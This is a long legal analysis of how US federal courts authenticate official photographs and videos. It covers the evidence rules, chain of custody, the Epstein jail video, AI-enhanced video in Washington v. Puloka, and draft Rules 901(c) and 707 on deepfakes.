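The information that makes a credential useful can also expose people. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs software that supports C2PA. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, and the metadata could identify her. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules but objects to careless design.

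C2PA encourages software makers to let people control what a credential includes, and the standard allows redaction. Leaving a field outside the hash, as the Pixel does with location data, protects privacy by letting the owner remove that field, but it also lets a forger change it. Golaszewski and colleagues propose separate signatures for such fields, so that someone could delete a location but not change it.

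Signed metadata raises more privacy concerns for a bystander who gives a press office a video of an arrest than for an official photographer, whose agency can sign in its own name and leave out the employee's. The press office should ask before publishing the bystander's credential, and could keep the full version in its own files.

The cost of credentials is a bigger problem for platforms than for governments. The software engineer Sean Goedecke estimates that credentials add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a social network, and platforms would also have to change how they re-encode uploads. An archive that stored 100 kilobytes of credentials for each of a million photographs would need 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The archive would spend more on staff time, especially to renew timestamps before certificates expire.

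## How do courts decide whether an official image is genuine?

A federal judge can let a jury see an official image without being sure that it is genuine. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the image is what the party offering it claims, and the jury then decides whether it is. The image of Levy Armstrong weeping would easily pass this test as proof of what the White House posted, but it should fail as proof of how she looked. Courts also traditionally presume that officials handled evidence properly, though since 2025 many judges have become less willing to accept the federal government's statements without proof. If the original is missing, a court can accept other proof of what it showed, but severe penalties for the loss generally require proof of bad intent.

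### The rules in the order a judge meets them

The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the current text, which dates from December 2024. A judge starts with relevance. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. That test is easy to meet, but the lawyer has to name the fact. Whether Levy Armstrong cried has almost no bearing on whether she committed a crime at Cities Church four days earlier, so a judge might keep both arrest photographs out of her trial at this step. The White House's post matters more to a claim that the government is prosecuting her for political reasons. Defense lawyers normally raise such claims with the judge before trial.

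Authentication under Rule 901(a) is the test of whether an item is what the party offering it claims. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes two standards of proof that the Supreme Court set in the 1980s. Under *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), a judge must normally find that the facts needed for admission are more likely true than not. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), some facts need only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find them, and courts apply this lighter standard to authentication. A judge who suspects that a photograph is fake may therefore have to admit it.

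A party usually authenticates a photograph by calling a witness who saw the scene and can testify that the picture shows it fairly and accurately. The witness need not be the photographer. If a fixed camera recorded something that nobody saw, a technician can describe the recording system and show that it produces accurate results. An expert or the jury can also compare the image with an already authenticated one, much as journalists did when they overlaid the two arrest photographs.

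Rule 902 makes some items *self-authenticating*, so the party offering them needs no outside proof of authenticity. Five kinds matter for official images:

- Rule 902(1) covers public documents that bear an official seal and signature.
- Rule 902(4) covers copies of official records that the custodian certifies as correct. A committee note in Justia's *Rule 902* points out that the rules of civil procedure offer a separate way to authenticate such records.
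- Rule 902(5) covers books, pamphlets and other publications "purporting to be issued by a public authority." Trial courts have applied it to government websites. A post on a private platform is less settled, though a verified official account should qualify.
- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
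- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies the copy by a process of digital identification. In practice this usually means comparing hashes.

The hearsay rule excludes most statements made outside the courtroom if a party offers them to prove that they are true. Only people can make statements under the rule, so an ordinary photograph isn't hearsay, although its caption may be. An altered photograph may be hearsay because the rules treat conduct as a statement if the person intended it to assert something, and an editor who adds tears to a woman's face is arguably asserting that she cried.

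Rule 803(8) makes a hearsay exception for public records. It covers an office's own activities and matters that officials observed while under a legal duty to report them. In criminal cases it excludes what law enforcement personnel observed, so prosecutors can't use it to replace an agent's testimony with the agent's paperwork. A judge can also reject a public record if the opponent shows that it is untrustworthy.

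Under Rule 1002, anyone who wants to prove what a photograph shows must normally produce the original. Rule 1001 defines "original" much more broadly than an archivist would, and for a digital file it includes any printout or screen display that accurately reflects the data. An accurate printout of the weeping image is therefore an "original" of that image. A lawyer who demands "the original" might receive the printout instead of the camera file, so it is safer to ask for the camera file by name.

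Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms as the original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to admit the copy. Rule 1005 lets a party prove the content of an official record with a certified copy. An altered version isn't a duplicate of the camera file, because it doesn't reproduce the file accurately.

Under Rule 403, a judge can still exclude evidence that passes all these rules if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. If an item is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, on request, to tell the jury to use it only for the permitted purpose.

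Except for the rules on privilege, the rules of evidence don't apply to grand juries, search warrants, sentencing or decisions about release. Kushner's February motion about Levy Armstrong's release conditions could therefore cite the weeping image without authenticating it. The exemption could also help the government, since a prosecutor could show a grand jury an altered photograph without a witness to vouch for it.

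### The weeping image, offered twice

The table applies these rules to the weeping image twice, first as Kushner might offer it and then as a prosecutor might.

| Rule | Offered to prove what the White House posted | Offered to prove how Levy Armstrong looked |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (401) | Relevant to a claim of political prosecution | Barely relevant to the charges |
| Authentication (901) | Easy, from the account, journalists' copies and the White House's replies to the press | Fails, because the evidence shows that the tears are false |
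| Official publication (902(5)) | Probably self-authenticating | Doesn't settle the question |
| Hearsay (801 and 803(8)) | Not hearsay, because Kushner doesn't offer the tears as true | Arguably hearsay, and outside the public-records exception |
| Original (1001 to 1003) | An accurate printout of the post is enough | Needs the camera file or an accurate copy of it |
| Unfair prejudice (403) | Small risk if the judge instructs the jury | Large risk for almost no value as proof |

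The prosecutor's attempt should fail, but the judge couldn't exclude the picture merely by disbelieving an agent who testified that Levy Armstrong wept. That testimony would be some evidence that the picture was accurate, so the defense would have to show that no reasonable jury could accept it. The defense could do so here, because the White House's picture has the same pixelation as Noem's and the husband's video shows a composed face. Someone whose arrest nobody else filmed would have much more trouble showing this.

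A prosecutor might also try to avoid the problem by claiming only that the file is a White House post. On a literal reading of Rule 901(a), evidence that it is one would authenticate the file, and jurors could then draw their own conclusions from the tears. But courts have usually also required proof of whatever facts make the item relevant. If the picture matters only because it shows a real expression, the prosecutor must offer evidence that the expression was real. Even on the literal reading, a post with invented tears should fail the relevance test because it isn't evidence of her demeanor, but the judge would have to notice that the lawyer's stated purpose differed from the actual one.

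### How self-authentication could mislead a court

Lawyers present most photographs to a jury through a witness, and the other side can ask that witness whether the scene looked like that. Self-authenticating evidence does not need a witness. This makes sense for a printed statute, where the only question is whether the government issued it, but a photograph also raises the question of whether it matches the scene.

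Suppose a protester sues over an injury during an arrest. The government offers a photograph from its own website in which her face is unmarked. A custodian certifies that the copy is correct, and a technician certifies that the hashes match. The certificates prove that the agency published this picture and that the copy is exact, but both would still be accurate if someone had used AI to remove a bruise before publication. A judge who let the government's lawyer argue from the picture that she was unhurt would be treating proof of where the picture came from as proof that it accurately shows her face.

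Judicial notice carries a similar risk. Under Rule 201, a court can accept a fact without proof if it comes from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question, and judges often treat government websites this way. In a civil case, the jury must then accept the fact as conclusive. A judge should take notice only that a website carried a picture, and leave witnesses to establish what happened.

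The source will become even easier to prove with time. Under Rule 901(b)(8), a party can authenticate a document or data that is at least 20 years old by showing that it was kept where one would expect and that its condition raises no suspicion. From January 2046, the weeping image could qualify simply because NARA had kept it in its files. A separate hearsay exception for old documents would not make the image admissible to prove that the tears were real, because it covers only documents from before 1998.

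Judges can prevent most of these errors by asking the party offering the picture what it is supposed to prove. If it is supposed to prove what happened, they can require a witness or the camera file in addition to the certificate. The opponent can still dispute a self-authenticated image before the jury, but only if they know there is something to dispute.

### Chain of custody

No federal evidence rule is devoted to chain of custody. Courts consider it under Rule 901(a) when an item's value depends on its condition. A thorough account of a digital photograph would cover five points:

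1. Who took the picture, when, and with what device.
2. How the file left the device, and whether anyone computed a hash at that point.
3. Who has had access to it since.
4. What they did to it, including cropping, blurring and format conversion.
5. Whether the exhibit matches the first file, and if not, how it differs.

Few parties need to prove all five. An agent who watched the arrest can vouch for a photograph even if its history is unknown, because the agent remembers the scene. When no witness can confirm what a surveillance video shows, proving it genuine depends much more on custody.

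If part of the account of who held an item is missing, judges usually admit the item and let the jury decide how much to trust it. Lawyers say that such gaps go to weight, not admissibility. This follows from the low threshold for admission, since a jury can often reasonably find that an item is unchanged even if one handover went unrecorded. The party offering the item doesn't have to rule out every possibility of tampering, and the opponent can cross-examine the people who held it. Judges exclude the item when the gap is so serious that finding it unchanged would be guesswork.

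This leniency suits a bag of drugs better than a digital photograph. Swapping the bag requires getting into the evidence room, but someone with a copy of a file can change a face within seconds and leave no trace that a juror could see. Courts therefore have good reason to require a hash or the camera file once the opponent has produced some evidence of alteration.

When the government has held the item, courts also presume that officials handled it properly. A defendant who alleges tampering must produce some evidence of it, not just suggest that an agent could have changed the file. This is one use of the wider *presumption of regularity*, which Kranz (2025) defines in *When Government Gets It Right* as "the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth."

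### The FBI's "raw" jail video

The Epstein jail video shows what can go wrong when the government leaves out part of a recording's history. The financier Jeffrey Epstein died in a federal jail in Manhattan in August 2019, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the FBI tried to answer conspiracy theories by releasing about 11 hours of what they called "full raw" surveillance footage, but the on-screen clock jumped from 11:58:58 p.m. to midnight.

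*Controversial video showing Jeffrey Epstein’s cell door before his death was ‘modified’* (Liddell, 2025) reports that *WIRED* examined the video's metadata with forensic experts. They concluded that someone had assembled the file from at least two clips, probably in Adobe Premiere Pro, and had saved it at least four times in 23 minutes. The magazine cautioned that the metadata "does not prove deceptive manipulation." Hany Farid told *WIRED* that he would not consider the file suitable for court and that the government should export the footage directly from the recording system.

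FBI documents later confirmed that *WIRED* was right about the editing and explained the reason for it. CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved* sets out what happened:

1. In June 2024 an agent got permission to destroy the FBI's master recording, which was in a warehouse in the Bronx, as "no longer pertinent" to a closed case.
2. In May 2025, when the Justice Department needed the footage again, the FBI found another copy on a digital recorder of the kind the jail used. An agent played it and recorded the screen, but this method missed 62 seconds before midnight.
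3. A specialist converted the recordings to another format, joined them in Premiere, trimmed surplus footage and adjusted the shape of the picture to make it look more natural.
4. After the release, Attorney General Bondi said that the jail's system reset every night and always lost that minute. The FBI's specialist had suggested a similar theory but had been unable to test it.
5. In September 2025 Congress released a version that included the missing minute. Nothing unusual happens in it.

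The metadata showed that someone had edited the file, but the reason became clear only from an account of who had done what. Nobody has shown that the footage itself was false. The description "raw" and Bondi's explanation were false, and a court that presumed officials were right would have accepted both.

The FBI could probably have authenticated the July file in court despite Farid's objection, because he applied a careful forensic examiner's standard, which is stricter than Rule 901(a). The specialist would have had to describe the file truthfully, as an edited screen recording with a gap. If the FBI had offered it as raw footage, it should have failed authentication, because it was not what the FBI claimed. An opponent could also have argued under Rule 1003 that admitting an incomplete copy was unfair when a fuller one existed.

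Congress's version fills the gap, but CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows* reports that it lacks metadata, runs at 4 frames per second compared with about 30 in the FBI's version, and has a much lower resolution. Video experts told the network that the difference might come from how the footage was exported from the recorder. If the FBI had kept its master recording, nobody would have had to choose between these copies.

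### Do courts still presume that officials acted properly?

The presumption also covers what government lawyers tell judges, and in that setting it has weakened sharply. ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases since January 2025 in which judges criticized Justice Department lawyers, and reported in July 2026 that more than 40 explicitly mentioned the presumption. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted over 35 cases by September 2025 in which courts distrusted the government's information, and over 60 by November. Just Security's count reached 90 by March 2026.

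Judges appointed by presidents of both parties have made these criticisms. In Maryland, Judge Paula Xinis told the government's lawyers that they had "destroyed" the presumption. In New Jersey, Judge Christine O'Hearn noted that the government had attributed a 2009 drug conviction to a detainee who would have been four years old at the time. She wrote that the court would no longer "blindly accept statements of fact" from the government unless someone with personal knowledge made them under oath. This is similar to how photographs are ordinarily authenticated, through a witness who saw the scene.

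The Justice Department told ProPublica that it stands by its lawyers' good faith. It also pointed out that a chief judge had overruled one of the critical orders, issued by a magistrate judge in Washington, D.C. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the department, found that most judges still accept the department's assertions and that doubts arise case by case. Counts of critical rulings don't show how often judges relied on the presumption without comment.

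The Supreme Court added to the uncertainty in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), on the president's power to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts reviewing the president's stated reasons are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free." Justice Clarence Thomas would have presumed the reasons valid, citing a landmark 1926 case on the presumption of regularity. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* describes the decision as a significant step toward the lower courts' skepticism. "Rejection" seems too strong. The key passage doesn't name the presumption, and the article acknowledges a narrower reading, that the Court simply set a high standard for removing a governor.

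Most of the rulings these publications describe concern detentions, subpoenas and officials' motives, and they don't establish that evidence rooms are unreliable. A defendant who alleges that agents altered a photograph still needs some evidence of it. The weeping image would help the defendant only a little, since the White House's communications staff made or posted it and had no role in keeping the prosecution's evidence.

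A judge who knows about the weeping image and the jail video has good reason to ask for more than a lawyer's assurance. The judge could order the prosecution to produce the camera file, any hash from the day of the arrest, and the person who handled the file. An office with good records could do this easily, and the judge wouldn't have to accuse anyone of lying.

### If the camera file is gone

Rule 1004 lets a party use other evidence, such as copies or testimony, to prove what a photograph showed if all the originals are gone, unless that party lost or destroyed them in bad faith. The same applies if the opponent controls the original, knew it would be needed at trial, and fails to produce it. If the government lost the camera file from Levy Armstrong's arrest, she could rely on Noem's pixelated copy, her husband's video and testimony from people who were there. Under Rule 1008, a jury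 decides whether such evidence accurately reflects the lost picture.

Penalties for losing evidence depend on the kind of case. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept because it expected litigation. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and it must be impossible to replace through discovery. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the loss. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

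An arrest makes both a prosecution and a civil suit foreseeable, so an agency would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to keep the camera file. It would more likely argue that copies survive. That defense would be sound if someone had an exact copy, but a copy with tears added to the person's face can't replace the original.

Criminal defendants have a harder test to meet when police lose evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, which spoiled samples that might have identified the attacker. The Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Youngblood's conviction stood, but newer DNA tests on the remaining evidence cleared him in 2000. Some state courts, including those of Connecticut and Tennessee, have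 rejected the bad-faith requirement under their own constitutions and instead weigh factors such as the importance of the evidence.

Bad faith depends largely on what officials knew when they lost the evidence. The police in *Youngblood* didn't know what the tests would show. Someone who changes a face in a photograph has seen the real one, so if that person then deletes the camera file, the defense has a much stronger argument for bad faith than if a records officer deletes the file a year later under a routine schedule. The destruction of the Epstein master recording looks closer to the routine case, because an agent requested permission and a prosecutor agreed.

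The defense must also show that the lost picture mattered to the charges. A camera file that showed empty hands would matter greatly if the government had published a version with a weapon. Levy Armstrong's real expression has little to do with what happened at the church, so losing the file would probably not end her prosecution. The loss would mainly weaken her argument about the government's motives, which the husband's video already supports.

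### AI-enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

Sometimes the source file survives and a party wants to show the jury an improved version. *Washington v. Puloka* (2024) is the best-known ruling on AI enhancement. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting at a sports bar near Seattle, which a bystander had filmed for about ten seconds on a phone. The unaltered video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defense wanted to add an AI-enhanced version.

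The defense's expert had used an AI tool to sharpen seven videos and smooth their blocky edges. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024), the prosecution's expert, a forensic video analyst, objected that the tool had added pixels, removed information and invented detail.

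On March 29, 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough of the King County Superior Court excluded the enhanced video. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), a law firm's memorandum, identifies several grounds:

- *General acceptance.* Washington applies the *Frye* test, which requires a scientific method to have general acceptance among experts in its field. The defense had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted this one.
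- *Reliability.* The defense had not shown that the tool was reliable.
- *Relevance.* The judge found that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown." The video therefore did not show what had happened.
- *Unfair prejudice.* The enhanced version was likely to capture jurors' attention beyond its value as proof.

The judge also warned of a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the AI worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

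Quinn Emanuel thinks that applying several standards at once made the video too hard to admit. That criticism is only partly fair, since evidence normally has to satisfy every rule that applies to it, and the failure to show acceptance or reliability was enough to exclude the video. The relevance ruling is more doubtful, because an enhanced video made from real footage probably has some tendency to show what happened, even if it includes invented detail. The danger of misleading jurors is a better reason to exclude it.

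*Puloka* is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other courts. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but thought courts might accept similar tools as the technology improved. In December 2025, *When AI Invents the Pixels*, in Criminal Legal News, still described it as the first major ruling on AI-enhanced video.

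Judges have also distrusted simpler tools. At Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 murder trial in Wisconsin, the defense argued that zooming in on a video with an Apple device might add pixels. Quinn Emanuel recounts that the judge gave prosecutors minutes to find an expert who could show otherwise, and they couldn't find one.

In federal court, a party could try to show an enhanced image as an *illustrative aid* under Rule 107, which covers material that helps jurors understand evidence but isn't evidence. The judge would have to consider whether the image would mislead jurors, and they normally could not take it into their deliberations. Draft Rules 707 and 901(c) would set new tests for AI output and suspected fabrications, but neither is in force.

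The ruling in *Puloka* deprived the jury of little, because jurors could still watch the bystander's original video. A judge would face a harder choice if an agency had used AI to sharpen its only photograph of an arrest and saved the result over the original file. The judge would have to either exclude the only picture or let jurors see details that the camera might never have recorded.

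## Should evidence rules change for AI fabrications?

The rules should probably change, though federal courts are unlikely to get a new rule soon. The judges and lawyers who draft the federal rules have written one for suspected deepfakes, draft Rule 901(c), but have not formally proposed it, and by November 2026 the project was stalling. The draft would help most with official images, which a party can now put before a jury without calling a witness. Its main weakness is that it covers only fabrications made with generative AI. It might not cover the weeping image, because nobody has established how the editor made the tears.

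### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. Its members include judges, private lawyers, a federal defender and a Justice Department lawyer, and Judge Jesse Furman chairs it. The report that Furman sent to the committee's parent body in May 2026 contains a working draft of Rule 901(c), which sets out these steps:

1. *Notice.* A party who plans to present evidence that an item is a fabrication must normally tell the other side before trial.
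2. *The challenger's showing.* The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated, wholly or partly.
3. *The proponent's showing.* The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

The report's summary places the last burden on the "opponent." This must be a mistake, because the rule's text and the committee's note both place it on the proponent.

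The last step is the main change. Today, testimony from a witness who recognizes the people in a suspicious video is usually enough to get it to the jury. According to the committee's note, such testimony would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still challenge it before the jury, just as a defendant can dispute a confession that a judge has ruled voluntary.

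The draft also applies to self-authenticating items, including official publications. If the protester whose bruise had vanished from the agency's photograph produced a medical record or a bystander's picture, the burden would probably shift to the agency to prove that its photograph was genuine.

A government lawyer could argue that the photograph is authentic because the agency did publish it. Under Rule 901(a), an item is authentic if it is what the proponent claims it is, and the draft's text doesn't change that. The note is better because it describes the proponent's task as showing that the item is not a deepfake. The committee should move that phrase into the rule, because judges can disregard a note.

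### The weeping image and a genuine video

In September 2026 Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's rules, proposed that the note list facts that could support a challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) gives all eight facts on the list. The table applies them to two hypothetical cases, one in which a prosecutor offers the weeping image to show Levy Armstrong's expression, and one in which a defendant simply calls a genuine body-camera video fake.

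| Possible sign of fabrication | Weeping image | Genuine body-camera video |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | Weak, because platforms also strip data from genuine pictures | None, if police kept the file |
| Inconsistent timestamps | None known | None |
| Unexplained edits or compression artifacts | A changed face beside unchanged pixelation | None |
| No native file, only a derivative | Yes, unless the government produces the camera file | None |
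| A gap in custody that allowed tampering | 33 unexplained minutes between the two posts | None, if the system logged access |
| Audio or synchronization glitches | Not applicable | None |
| Known use of generative AI by the proponent | Arguable, since the White House uses it but prosecutors would offer the image | Perhaps, for writing reports |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | The husband's video | Only the defendant's word |

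The challenge to the weeping image should succeed. The prosecutor would then have to persuade the judge, and an agent's testimony that Levy Armstrong wept would not ordinarily be enough.

The defense would first have to show that the draft rule covers the picture. The rule applies to challenges "on the ground that" generative AI fabricated the item, and its note requires evidence of AI fabrication. The defense could point to the reporters who got nearly identical faces from Gemini and Grok, which is probably enough for a reasonable person to suspect AI. But the rule would no longer apply if the White House proved that an employee had painted the tears by hand, even though the picture would be just as false.

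Capra defends limiting the rule to AI fakes, arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect and that a broader rule would unsettle the law on social media evidence. This is a weak case for treating a skillful manual edit differently, especially as the person in the picture rarely knows what software the editor used. Furman suggested covering every kind of fake, which would also spare the committee from defining generative AI.

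The draft would not hinder Kushner, who wants to show what the White House told the public about Levy Armstrong. It does not apply to a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake.

The genuine video raises the opposite problem, which the note calls the *liar's dividend*. As people learn about deepfakes, real recordings become easier to dismiss. Hany Farid told Axios (*Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence*, 2025) that a false claim of tampering with body-camera footage "could gain some traction" where people distrust the police. Under the draft, an unsupported claim would not trigger an inquiry, and the officer's testimony would be enough to admit the video.

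Judges can already stop lawyers from making the same claim to the jury without evidence. The note cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a federal court in New York undid a judgment for the defense after its lawyer baselessly called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured." In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the Fourth Circuit upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the case. A judge would probably also exclude the weeping image if a defendant used it to cast doubt on unrelated police footage.

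The right outcome is less clear if the defendant signs a sworn statement that he is not the man in the video. Furman thought this might be enough to shift the burden. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. If sworn denials usually worked, the Justice Department could be right that the rule would encourage challenges, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. But a police department with the original file, an access log and an early hash could often meet the burden without an expert, so the expense and delay would fall mainly on agencies that keep poor records.

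The department's lawyer, Elizabeth Shapiro, also asked how a challenger could show fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra's list partly answers this, because most of the signs concern the file's history or outside evidence rather than what is visible in the picture. The list would also give agencies a reason to keep camera files that records law only arguably protects, since offering a derivative without the native file would count against them. Someone with no recording of their own would still depend on the agency to hand over its files.

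### Draft Rule 707 and AI enhancement

Draft Rule 707 concerns output that its user admits came from AI. An expert who relies on AI must already satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods reliably applied. But a technician who only ran the machine can arguably present its conclusion without showing that its methods are reliable and were reliably applied. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements even when no expert testifies.

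The version published for comment in August 2025, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "simple scientific instruments." Many commenters thought the coverage too broad and the exception too vague. The committee's 2026 redraft makes four main changes:

- It covers only artificial intelligence, using a definition from a federal statute.
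- It replaces the exception for instruments with one for facts that a court can judicially notice. Capra's example was distances from Google Maps.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as validation studies, can be enough.
- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.

If an agency's only photograph of a car shows a blurred license plate, an agent might sharpen it with AI and offer the new picture to prove the number. A forensic analyst who testified to the number after the same process would have to satisfy Rule 702, so Rule 707 should cover the picture. The judge would consider whether anyone had tested the tool on similar images, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone else could reproduce the result. A tool that invents plausible detail should normally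 fail this review. If the agency did not keep the tool's log, as NARA's August memorandum often allows, it would find the rule harder to satisfy.

Rule 707 might not apply when AI only brightens a dark photograph so that jurors can see a red coat, because a witness would not need to be an expert to describe the coat. This boundary would cause disputes. The Justice Department raised a related problem in a letter in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), warning that parties would have to work out, sometimes long afterward, which parts of a joint task people had done and which parts machines had done. Image editing often raises this problem, because an officer may choose one of several AI outputs and then crop it by hand.

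Rule 707 would not have changed the outcome in *Puloka*, where the defense had an expert. It probably wouldn't apply to the weeping image either, because invented tears do not take the place of an expert's opinion.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces accurate results. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) says the committee also planned to clarify how this rule fits with Rule 707. The redrafted note states that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to admit AI output that Rule 707 covers.

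### The burden of proof in Rule 104

In May the committee also recommended publishing amendments to Rule 104, which governs how judges decide whether evidence is admissible. A new sentence in Rule 104(a) would require the proponent to prove preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence "unless otherwise provided in these rules." This would write the *Bourjaily* standard into the text, but it would not raise the standard for authenticating photographs, because Rule 901(a) sets its own, lower standard.

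The change to Rule 104(b) could matter more. The proponent would have to show that a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant, and the judge could consider other evidence in deciding. If a prosecutor offered the weeping image as proof of Levy Armstrong's expression, the judge could watch the husband's video before deciding whether the picture made any fact more probable. But the test is still lenient, so the amendment can't replace Rule 901(c).

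### How often do fabrications reach court?

The main evidence against changing the rules now is a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. The survey went to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialized courts, and 931 (45%) responded. Only fifteen of them (1.6%) reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen this once.

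The same survey suggests that judges already apply something like the draft's first burden. Among those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority still thought the rules should address deepfakes. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that an unsupported objection would fail in most federal courtrooms.

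However, the survey counts only challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody questions. One response described a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted someone for events that never happened. The fabrication came out in open court only when the court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has shown that generative AI produced the material. The case is still relevant to official images, because government lawyers evidently believed the recording despite having every opportunity to examine it.

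State courts have seen more obvious fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in a video, Exhibit 6C, had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* describes the video as apparently the first deepfake that a party submitted as authentic evidence and a judge detected. Kolakowski threw out the case in September 2025. Because the video was crude, the case doesn't show that judges would detect better fakes.

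Newer decisions are harder to reconcile. Capra told the committee that a New York appeals court had excluded a video as a possible deepfake. The dissent objected that the majority had made the proponent disprove fabrication. In the Eastern District of Virginia, a federal judge held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. According to Capra, draft Rule 901(c) would change both results. This conflict is a better argument for a rule than the number of cases, because the outcome may now depend on which court hears the case.

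The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defense lawyers have also begun to use a "deepfake defense," claiming that genuine evidence is fake.

### Who wants a new rule?

The committee wants to finish a rule and hold it until the need is clear. This is attractive because rulemaking is slow. A rule published in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, so one published a year later would presumably have to wait until December 2029.

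The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish Rule 901(c) for comment at once. The Justice Department thought the rule wasn't ready and the existing rules were adequate, since prosecutors and courts have handled edited photographs for years. A committee member who agreed with the department pointed out that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. The threat of prosecution is a weaker deterrent for official images, because an agent can offer a picture from a government website without knowing that a press office altered it.

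Outside the committee, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued since 2020 that courts have the tools they need. She still held that view in a talk summarized by Starling Lab (2026).

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, wants judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. In 2024 she told Law360 (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*) that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and that the committee had dismissed her idea "out of hand." Draft Rule 901(c) now adopts part of her idea by having the judge decide authenticity once the challenger has produced evidence.

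Judges are probably not much better at spotting fakes. In a paper summarized by Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three scholars question whether the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic. But judges have other advantages, since they can order a party to produce the camera file, hear experts before trial and learn from one case to the next.

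Money is another concern. Delfino (2025) warned in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* that fights over deepfakes could widen the gap between richer and poorer litigants. The draft adds to this worry because it requires the challenger to produce evidence first. In a dispute over an official photograph, the challenger is often a defendant with little money, while the government holds the files.

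Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a scholar of law and computer science, proposed a deepfake rule before the committee wrote its own. In the version given in NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), the challenger must show that a jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated the evidence. The proponent must then show that the evidence's probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. According to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, Capra disliked both this rule and their separate proposal on AI output.

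The balancing test is the weaker part of their rule. A convincing fake of a crucial event looks highly probative, so a judge could admit it without deciding whether it was genuine. But their word "altered" fits official photographs better than the committee's "fabricated, in whole or in part," and their rule also covers more than generative AI.

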